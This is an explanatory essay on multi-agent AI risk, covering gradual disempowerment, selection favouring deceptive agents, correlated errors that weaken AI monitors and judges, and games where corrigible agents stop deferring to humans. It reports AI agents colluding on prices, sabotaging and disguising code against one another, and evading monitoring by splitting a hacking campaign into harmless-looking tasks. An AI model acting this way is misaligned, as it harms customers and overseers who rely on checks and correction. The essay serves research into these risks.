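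A group can fail without appearing to break down. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how humanity could die out without any single person or machine being the cause.

In the main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers to make profitable decisions. The software soon replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other. Their robots can build almost anything, so they no longer need supplies from anyone else. People receive many cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case, because competition policy judges companies largely by their effect on consumers. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors have few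 records. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and governments that demand better reports. In the banking version, countries with loose rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Each version ends the same way. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person stops, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the concept, explains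 that the structure of a market can account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms can.

Competition supplies the negative feedback in this process. A company that brings back human managers loses business until it automates again or closes, so replacing or repairing one company's AI changes little. Critch concludes that people need to reduce competitive pressure as well as align individual agents.

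Some readers objected that the story has an unstated assumption that the companies are misaligned. An aligned company could automate everything, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished. But finding out what shareholders wish takes time. A board might review its automated chief executive monthly at first, then reluctantly stop because rivals without reviews move faster.

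How serious this is depends on how much the reviews slow a company's growth. Suppose two companies start with equal capital, and the one without reviews grows by 12% a year. If the company with reviews grows by 10%, it will have 37% of their combined capital after thirty years. If it grows by 11.9%, it will have 49%. The story therefore holds only if human oversight is a considerable burden, or if competition is so fierce that even a small burden is fatal.

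### When people are no longer needed

Kulveit and colleagues explain why such an economy might stop serving people even if no AI system tried to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

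In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to supply what wage earners will buy. States also have reason to look after their citizens, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations. Ideas depend on people too, since a belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

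If AI systems do the work, these reasons weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore its citizens. Losses in one area also lead to losses in another, because companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on influencing law and public opinion, which helps them automate further. This positive feedback undermines the obvious remedy of using the state to protect people from the economy.

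The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. Suppose people receive 60 of a total income of 100. If the total grows to 1,000 and their share falls to 10%, they receive 100. They are richer, but they direct a tenth of the economy instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost three times as much, the same 100 buys what 33 did before. If this continues long enough, it becomes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

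History is less reassuring than it seems, because even brutal societies in the past relied on people. Kulveit and colleagues think these societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, which limited how long the harm could last. An economy that no longer needed people could go on failing them indefinitely, and its stability would prolong the harm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and a similar scenario for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The same upheaval could stop that progress, for example if unemployed workers elected a government that restricts automation, or if unrest disrupted the factories that make computer chips. The partial answer from Kulveit and colleagues is that AI could also help states shape opinion and make it harder for people to organise. They acknowledge that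 people might keep an income through shares or redistribution, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition may change the agents as well as the companies that use them. Hendrycks argues that natural selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, and not genes or reproduction. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies use different agents, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers copy what works.

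He imagines some companies instructing their agents never to break the law, while others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the looser instruction has more options, so it will tend to earn more. If p is the share of looser agents, s is their advantage, and companies copy agents in proportion to earnings, each round of copying changes the share by

p(1 − p)s ÷ (1 + ps).

If the looser agents have a 5% advantage and start with a 1% share of the population, the first round raises their share by only 0.05 percentage points. At a share of one half, a round adds 1.2 points, because selection works fastest when the population is most varied. Even if nobody intends it, the looser agents become a majority after 95 rounds, which takes less than two years if companies update their agents weekly.

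Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be "selfish", by which he means that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, but the definition is so broad that it could also apply to a power loom. His more worrying claim is that selection will favour deception and the pursuit of power. An agent can gain customers by only appearing useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on this argument to warn that people may find an "ecosystem of competing AIs" difficult to control in the long run.

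Regulators could use fines to reverse this selection. If fines turn the 5% advantage into a 5% disadvantage, the same formula shows the share of looser agents falling from one half to less than 1% in 90 rounds. Tomašev and colleagues propose fees, bonds and entry tests to change which behaviour is profitable. But if detection is poor, agents instructed not to get caught will spread even more easily.

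Tomašev and colleagues also agree with much of the critics' account of the problem, and Baronchelli finds their warning about an unplanned economy of agents persuasive. Neither relies only on interactions between agents to protect people.

Building one AI system instead of many would not prevent gradual disempowerment. A single model that every employer used could displace as many workers as a thousand specialised ones. The number of owners does matter, because a sole owner who becomes worried can slow down alone, while competing owners need an agreement and a way to enforce it.

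### From tools to agents

Hendrycks needs a varied population for selection to act on. Other critics doubt that the variety will last.

1. AI systems that only advise people lose to agents that act for themselves.
2. Agents with wider abilities and more resources improve faster, so the leaders pull away from the rest.
3. One agent, or one alliance, becomes strong enough to prevent any rival from catching up.
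4. Even if no single agent wins, a group may become so well organised that it acts as one.
5. A population of limited agents is therefore a passing stage, and its checks and balances will disappear when they matter most.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues for the first step. A tool AI, in his sense, answers questions and leaves people to act, like a map program that suggests a route the driver may ignore. Some researchers hoped that very capable systems could stay safe by remaining tools. Branwen argues that agents have two advantages over tool AIs.

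Speed is the simpler reason to remove people from a task. If a person's approval takes half of a task's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In general, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the human share of the time. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also stop adding anything useful. In contests where human players worked with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, many wins came from exploiting the human partners' mistakes.

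The second advantage is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that adapts to its early results can sometimes reach an answer with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

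Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Developers have since moved in the direction he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that laboratories are trying to make AI more agent-like because their users want it.

That supports the first step of the argument but not the later ones, because a large group of limited agents still consists of agents. Drexler's scheme of AI services allows for agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about them is "assumed, not debated". Others reply that specialisation matters more than competition between tools and agents. In their view, most of a system's intelligence comes from large models that learn to make predictions from fixed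 data, and the part that acts can be small. Agents would then be common, but many could share the same tools, and none would need every ability itself.

### From many agents to one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A democratic world government or a worldwide dictatorship would qualify, as could an AI system. A singleton could end arms races like those that drive Critch's story, but if it had the wrong goals, no one else would have the power to correct it.

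In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered how a leading AI project might become a singleton. That depends largely on how fast the technology improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If abilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, which can probably still resist it. If abilities double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and the same six-month lead could be decisive, provided that the rival cannot copy or steal the leader's advances.

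Hendrycks, who fears competition among many agents, thinks a sudden jump to one dominant system is less likely. He expects agents to multiply and improve at particular tasks, as they have so far, and he points out that several agents can work in parallel. His argument and Bostrom's describe different futures, so critics cannot simply add the two dangers together. A period of competition could still end with one winner. If directing work by instruction inside one system took few enough resources, the reasoning that led Miller and Drexler to expect firms among small programs would give grounds to expect very large firms, and perhaps only one.

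### When a group is itself an agent

Agents might also unite without any of them defeating the others. *Group Agency* (2011), by List and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit, examines which groups of people qualify as agents. In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, List said that such a group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not, even if it shows emergent behaviour. List named the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest surviving group agents.

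List and Pettit also studied how a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three AI reviewers may release a payment only if the invoice is genuine and the goods have arrived.

| Reviewer | Is the invoice genuine? | Have the goods arrived? | Release the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

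The majority view is inconsistent even though each reviewer's own view is consistent. The group needs a procedure for settling the conflict if it is to act sensibly. If it votes on the two conditions and then draws the conclusion from the results, it releases a payment that two of its three members would have refused. An overseer who knew only how each reviewer would decide alone would predict a refusal. This is one reason to treat an organised group as an agent with judgements of its own.

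By these conditions, thousands of booking agents competing for seats are probably closer to the crowd, since they have no common goal. A team with a shared record of its task, a coordinator and access to tools is much closer to the company. Patchwork AGI could start as a crowd and become a company once someone added a good coordinator. A regulator who examined its parts one at a time would still see separate systems.

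Better performance alone does not make a group an agent. When Franklin asked whether the AI incidents of 2026 were early signs of group agency, part of List's answer was about pooling judgements. In the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller imagined a student who gave the class's most common answer to each question in multiple-choice exams. This imaginary student did much better on average than the real ones. The class had produced better answers without having any goals as a class, and a group of AI agents could presumably do the same.

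Supporters of distributed designs can try to prevent these conditions by denying a group permanent shared memory, giving its members separate tasks, or disbanding it when its job is done. Drexler's bounded services and the compartments that Tomašev and colleagues propose would both help. But shared goals and memory also make a group useful, so its owners will have a reason to restore them.

### Four factual questions

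Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much it matters whether people direct the economy if they are well provided for. Much of the rest depends on four questions that mathematics and experiments can help answer.

1. *Do more agents, more links and more variety make a system steadier?* Supporters expect other agents to make up for the failure of one. Critics expect links to spread failures, and expect apparently different agents to fail together because they share models or data.
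2. *Is a group of safe agents itself safe?* If it is, developers can rely mainly on testing each agent. If conflict, collusion or new abilities often arise among agents that are safe alone, groups need their own tests and limits.
3. *Can groups of agents police themselves?* Supporters expect agents to report and restrain one another when the rules reward it. Critics expect the monitors to miss disguised misconduct or to join in.
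4. *Will many agents outperform one, and for how long?* Distributed designs are much easier to maintain if they are also the most profitable. If a single system does the same work better or more cheaply, people will have to give up some performance to keep the many, and their competitors may not.

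## Whether more agents, more links and more variety make a system steadier

In 1972 Robert May showed that large systems assembled at random tend to become less steady as they gain more parts and links. Until the 1970s, many ecologists expected the richest ecosystems to be the steadiest, because a fox that can eat rabbits, voles and birds will not starve in a bad year for rabbits. Supporters of distributed designs reason in much the same way when they expect other agents to step in for one that fails.

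### May's condition

May considered a system at rest, such as a lake with steady fish populations, and asked what happens after a small disturbance. He assumed that each part would recover if left alone, and measured time so that this self-damping has a strength of 1. But the parts also push one another, and each push is as likely to increase a disturbance as to reduce it. If S is the number of parts, C the share of pairs that interact and σ the typical strength of a link, a large system almost certainly returns to rest when

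σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not when σ√(SC) is above 1.

Roughly speaking, each part receives pushes from about SC others. Because the pushes have random signs, they partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. Once that strength exceeds 1, self-damping can no longer offset it.

Suppose a tenth of all pairs interact, with a typical strength of 0.3. With 100 parts, σ√(SC) is 0.95 and the system is stable. With 120 parts, it is 1.04 and the system is unstable, although each new part is as stable on its own as the others. The limit is 111 parts, and a system just below it recovers slowly. With 100 parts, the most persistent disturbances fade about twenty times more slowly than they would in a part on its own.

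Weaker links allow a larger system. Halving the typical strength to 0.15 raises the limit fourfold, to 444 parts. May inferred that a species should interact weakly with many others or strongly with only a few.

May also looked at compartments, using computer simulations of small random systems that Ashby, who built the homeostat, had run with a colleague. He used their results to show that a community of twelve species with 15% of pairs linked would almost never be stable. If the same number of links joined species only within three separate groups of four, the community would be stable 35% of the time.

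May's formula gives the same value with or without the grouping, because each species still has the same number of links. The grouping helps because small systems have no sharp threshold for stability, so a group of four may be stable by chance. Tomašev and colleagues propose compartments for agent markets. In a market of thousands of agents, large compartments would make recovery more likely only if they also reduced the number or strength of each agent's links, though they could still keep a disturbance from spreading beyond the compartment where it began.

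### Why real ecosystems escape the limit

Natural ecosystems contain far more species than May's condition seems to allow. One reason is that their links are not random. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out separate conditions for different kinds of pairs. Applied to the example above, with link strengths that follow a bell curve, their formulas give very different limits:

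| Kind of pair | Condition for stability | Largest stable system |
|---|---|---|
| One gains and the other loses, as with predator and prey | 0.36 × σ√(SC) < 1 | 841 parts |
| Random, as in May's model | σ√(SC) < 1 | 111 parts |
| Both gain or both lose, in equal proportions | 1.64 × σ√(SC) < 1 | 41 parts |

The difference comes from feedback, which is negative between predators and prey. Two species that help each other create positive feedback, because a gain for one benefits the other, which then helps the first even more. Competition also creates positive feedback, because when one competitor declines, its rival grows and pushes it down further.

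Predator–prey pairs do not fully explain why nature has so many species. Allesina and Tang found that arranging these pairs as in realistic food webs made the systems less stable. In one set of simulations, the largest stable system fell from about 1,200 species to 461 under the less favourable of two arrangements. Weak links, which are very common in real food webs, also made predator–prey systems less stable. Allesina and Tang suggest that the two effects might offset each other in nature, but do not demonstrate this.

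All these conditions concern whether a system recovers from small disturbances, not whether it survives large ones, so a system like the budworm's forest can fail to meet them and still last.

Any application to AI is an analogy. To use May's condition on a group of agents, someone would have to measure how strongly each agent's behaviour affects the others and how quickly an agent returns to normal when left alone. Some agents may not return at all. The distinction between kinds of pairs may still carry over to agents. An agent that tests another's code and reports the faults acts somewhat like a predator, since more faults lead to more corrections and then to fewer faults. Two agents that copy each other's habits are more like species that help each other, and so were the copies of Claude that answered warmth with more warmth.

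If the analogy holds, the same number of new links could steady a group if they correct errors or unsettle it if they amplify them. Competition between agents would not by itself steady the group. Two rival sellers resemble two competing species, and if the stronger can use its profits to take more customers from the weaker, the market may end up with a single seller.

### Banks that protect themselves in the same way

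May later studied banks with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, and in a 2011 article in *Nature* they argued that varied investments, though prudent for each bank, can make all banks alike. A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of investment is less likely to fail. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they are all exposed to the same losses.

For example, suppose two banks can lend in two cities. Each year, the loans in each city have a 10% chance of losing 12% of their value and a 2% chance of losing 30%, independently of the other city. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its money.

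If two banks each lend in a different city, each has a 12% chance of failing in a year, and both fail together in about 1.4% of years. If each bank divides its money equally between the cities, it survives a moderate loss in one city, and its chance of failing drops to about 5%. But the banks now hold identical loans, so whenever one fails, the other does too, and the chance that the country loses both more than triples to about 5%.

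Companies that use AI could make the same mistake. A hospital might sensibly check each scan with three leading models instead of one. If every hospital chose the same three, each would be safer, but a flaw common to all three would affect every hospital at once. A regulator inspecting the hospitals one by one would find three models in each and might conclude that the health service had plenty of variety.

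### Five checkers with a shared blind spot

*Correlated failure* is when many parts fail at once because they share a model, data or a situation. Even a little of it can undo most of the benefit of having several checkers.

Suppose five AI checkers examine every payment an agent makes, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, all five will miss the same faulty payment once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all five, such as a kind of forged invoice that was in none of their training data. Each checker still misses 10% of faulty payments, so testing them one at a time would show no change. But about 2% of faulty payments (a fifth of 10%) now get past all five, 2,000 times as many as before.

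Additional checkers cannot bring the figure below 2% if they have the same blind spot. The same arithmetic applies to layered defences, so it is important to measure how much AI systems' errors overlap.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly, because two good models will agree on right answers. In one set of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

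Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made somewhat more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors do not explain the whole difference. But applying to more employers helped much less than it would have if the employers had judged applicants independently.

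Variety did not always help in these simulations. Employers as a group did best at hiring well-qualified applicants when they used the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure of similarity that allows for agreement by chance. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the simplest form of the measure gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model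 chooses and how confident it is.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, one judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This matters for markets in which AI judges decide whether an agent has done its job, because a judge is likely to overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

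### Nine judges worth two

Studies from 2026 have estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. When r is 0, nine judges are worth nine. When r is 1, they are worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same calculation, adding more judges with this correlation could never raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected by chance. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

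Kohli judged the models' answers against the majority view of 100 people, so on ambiguous questions a model that disagreed with the majority may not have been mistaken. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent as the models, assuming that the people who answered were interchangeable.

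Models' errors also overlap on other kinds of tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90% for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

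Using models from different companies helps only partly, because their judgements can still be correlated. Kohli's three most similar pairs each combined models from two companies. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying judgements, which is usually higher than the correlation between their votes. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1, so asking it again gave almost no new information. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, which is lower but still far from independent.

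Li and Hai describe each model's judgement as a mixture of a factor that all the models share and noise of its own, so the calculation for the five checkers can be redone with a measured correlation instead of an invented one. If each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.6, about 1% of faults get past all five. That is half the figure in the invented example, but still about a thousand times the figure for independent checkers. A single checker that missed 1% of faults would do as well as the five. With twenty checkers like these five, about one fault in 600 would get past them all.

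These figures assume that one objection is enough to stop a payment. Under majority voting, even an unlimited number of these checkers would miss about 5% of faults. Letting any one checker stop a payment catches more faults but also stops more legitimate payments, so the best rule depends on what each mistake costs. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the number of votes required according to those costs reduced losses by 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to 16%. A better voting rule can therefore help a committee use its existing variety, but it does not make the checkers more varied.

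Voting works well on some tasks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that correct answers to an open-ended problem agree, while wrong answers may differ from one another. If 40% of models solve an equation and the rest give dozens of different wrong answers, the correct answer wins easily. But a decision to approve or refuse a payment has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken votes go to it.

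### Agents that make the same move

Similar models can also cause trouble by acting alike when none has made a factual error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several cases. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen decided to create a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive without saying what. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

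Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does worse if they all do it. The agents could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. In a more varied group, some players might have kept cooperating, and the loss might have been smaller.

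The most extreme result came from agents trying to get their jobs accepted by a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often may help an agent when the others don't, but when they all do it, the system spends its capacity on requests instead of jobs.

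This failure comes from a lack of variety, but there are remedies besides using more varied models. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing resources, though it says this depends on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate. Computer networks have long avoided similar jams by making each device wait a random time before trying again, and identical agents could follow such a rule as well as varied ones. But random timing only prevents agents from acting at the same moment. It does not give a checker knowledge that its copies lack, and Li and Hai's repeated runs suggest that adding randomness to a model's answers does not either.

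Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and many will not be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The agents in the experiments had nearly identical starting points, so the results are good evidence that conformity can cause a collapse, but they give little indication of how often this would happen in a market of agents with different owners and instructions.

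### Why designers may still want copies

Having similar agents also has advantages. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which reduces misalignment within the group, and that agents can exchange information much faster than people. Copies are also likely to interpret an instruction the same way, which helps avoid clashes like the one Hammond and colleagues describe between two driving rules.

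Anthropic's results limit this argument. The eighteen agents that chose the same branch name each needed a different one. Copies coordinate easily when they should all do the same thing, such as pull over to the right. When they should do different things, such as search different parts of a program or use a machine at different times, they need something to tell them apart. A coordinator can assign them roles, but this requires some central direction.

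Checking is harder to arrange, because assigning a model a new role does not give it new knowledge. A copy of the agent that wrote a contract may read it more carefully as a critic but still miss a law that the author overlooked. Designers could therefore use copies for the work and different systems for the checks. The measurements above suggest that a model from another company would be only a modest improvement. A check that does not depend on a model's judgment may add more, such as running a program to see whether it crashes or looking at a bank's record to see whether a payment has arrived.

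Tomašev and colleagues recommend research into rules that would keep a market diverse and prevent any one group from dominating it. Such rules would work against commercial pressure, because each customer has a reason to choose the most accurate model available, and the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

### What remains undecided

It is unclear whether groups of agents have a threshold like May's. Researchers could test for one by adding agents to a working group, introducing a small fault after each addition and measuring how long the group takes to recover. If recovery slowed steadily as the group grew, the group would probably be approaching a limit. The same experiment could compare links that correct errors with links that spread them, a difference that matters more in Allesina and Tang's mathematics than the number of agents.

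It is also unclear how far the measured overlap in errors applies to agents at work. Most of the evidence comes from questions with a fixed set of answers, and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Agents with different tools, memories and instructions may fail in more varied ways. But if errors keep becoming more alike as accuracy improves, newer models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

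Making a model less similar to others without reducing its abilities is also an open problem, according to Goel and colleagues. By Kohli's formula, halving the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2, a considerable gain but still far short of nine.

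## Whether safe agents make a safe group

Overlapping errors among checkers would matter less if the agents they check rarely did anything wrong. Developers train and test each agent before release to try to prevent wrongdoing, but this protects people only if the agents stay safe when they work together. *Composition of safety* concerns whether a group has a safety property that each of its agents has.

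Some safety properties carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent in a group can delete files, the group cannot delete files either. Other properties do not carry over, for purely logical reasons. Suppose a hospital has a rule that no agent may both read patients' records and publish on the web. One agent reads the records and writes notes in a shared folder. Another has no access to the records but publishes whatever appears in the folder. Both obey the rule, but together they put information from patients' records on the web. The hospital could instead require that nothing from the records reach the web by any route, but nobody can check that rule by looking at one agent at a time.

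A safety property can also fail in a group simply because the group is large. If each of 1,000 agents has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a serious mistake on a given day, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all avoid one is only about 37%.

Attackers have already exploited a gap like the one in the hospital's rule. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then had other copies of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the harm in the individual tasks.

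### Agents that accept correction only when alone

The hospital's agents never had to choose between their task and their overseer. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, asked whether agents that each accept correction would still do so as a group. They started from an existing model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, ask the human and wait, or switch itself off. It does not know how much the action is worth to the human, who does know. Waiting therefore has a benefit, because the human can stop a harmful action, but also a cost, because the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it waits as long as

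|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

where μ is the value it expects from the action, σ is its uncertainty and β measures how error-prone the human is. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it is confident enough to act without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues then added a second agent under the same human. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate, but they know each other's beliefs. Any given outcome is worth the same to everyone, although the agents may disagree about how much it will be worth. An agent counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is switched off.

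In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table gives the first agent's expected value, then the second's.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
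|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

With the other agent off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting 0.48. With both on, the first does better by acting, whether the second acts or waits. The second can predict this, and its best reply is to act too. Both launch their campaigns without asking, because the marketing manager might otherwise mistakenly run only the other agent's campaign. By their own estimates, they would have done better if both had waited.

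Agrawal and colleagues also proved that correctability carries over to a group of any size when the values of the agents' actions add up. Each agent's choice between acting and waiting then doesn't depend on what the others contribute, because their contribution is the same either way. But even a fixed bonus for acting together can stop correctability from carrying over. Suppose an agent acts only if it expects to gain more than 0.5. If it expects 0.4 on its own, it waits. If its partner acts and the bonus is 0.15, it expects 0.55, so it acts too.

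The paper calls the additive case "knife-edge", which is fair if the guarantee must hold for all agents. A particular agent may tolerate some departure from additivity. One that expected 0.1 would still wait for the human if its partner acted, even with the same bonus. The result also depends on the human's mistakes. As β approaches zero, the limit in the formula grows without bound, and waiting becomes at least as good as acting, however the actions combine. In this model, overseers whose judgement the agents trust can keep the group correctable.

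That remedy may not work when the agents have different owners. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each scores 6. If both act, they get in each other's way and score 3 each. If only one acts, it scores 4 and the other scores 2. Each system therefore does best by matching what the other does. With these numbers, a system should wait unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. A credible way to promise restraint would change this, but better judgement by either government would not.

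The agents in these examples wait only when waiting serves their goals. Christiano expected such systems to be fragile, and they can fail even when acting alone. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related design, in which an AI system learns what a person wants while helping them. The system can stop cooperating with correction if the two interact for more than one round, the person makes mistakes or giving feedback has a downside. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had studied narrower cases with two agents. None of this work settles how agents would behave in a group if they valued correction for its own sake.

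### Sellers that stop competing

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication might help agents agree to wait. It can also help them agree on things that harm outsiders. Anthropic ran pricing games with three to eight agents, each of which bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of offers.

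The sellers might not need messages to keep prices high, because undercutting the others can lose a seller money. Suppose four sellers buy at 10, charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, so each earns 100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.90 takes all the customers and earns 390 that round. If the others see the cut and charge 10 from then on, it earns nothing more, whereas keeping its price at 14 would have earned it 400 over four rounds and more after that. The public board makes every cut visible, so each seller can expect this response without being threatened.

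Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because companies that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the silent agents' prices settled or how many games it ran. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence of collusion.

### Three agents and one program

In another Anthropic test, the agents could not all carry out their instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

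With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked out the rest, and some ended when all but one gave up.

Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In many of the successful runs, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent apologised for having "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised.

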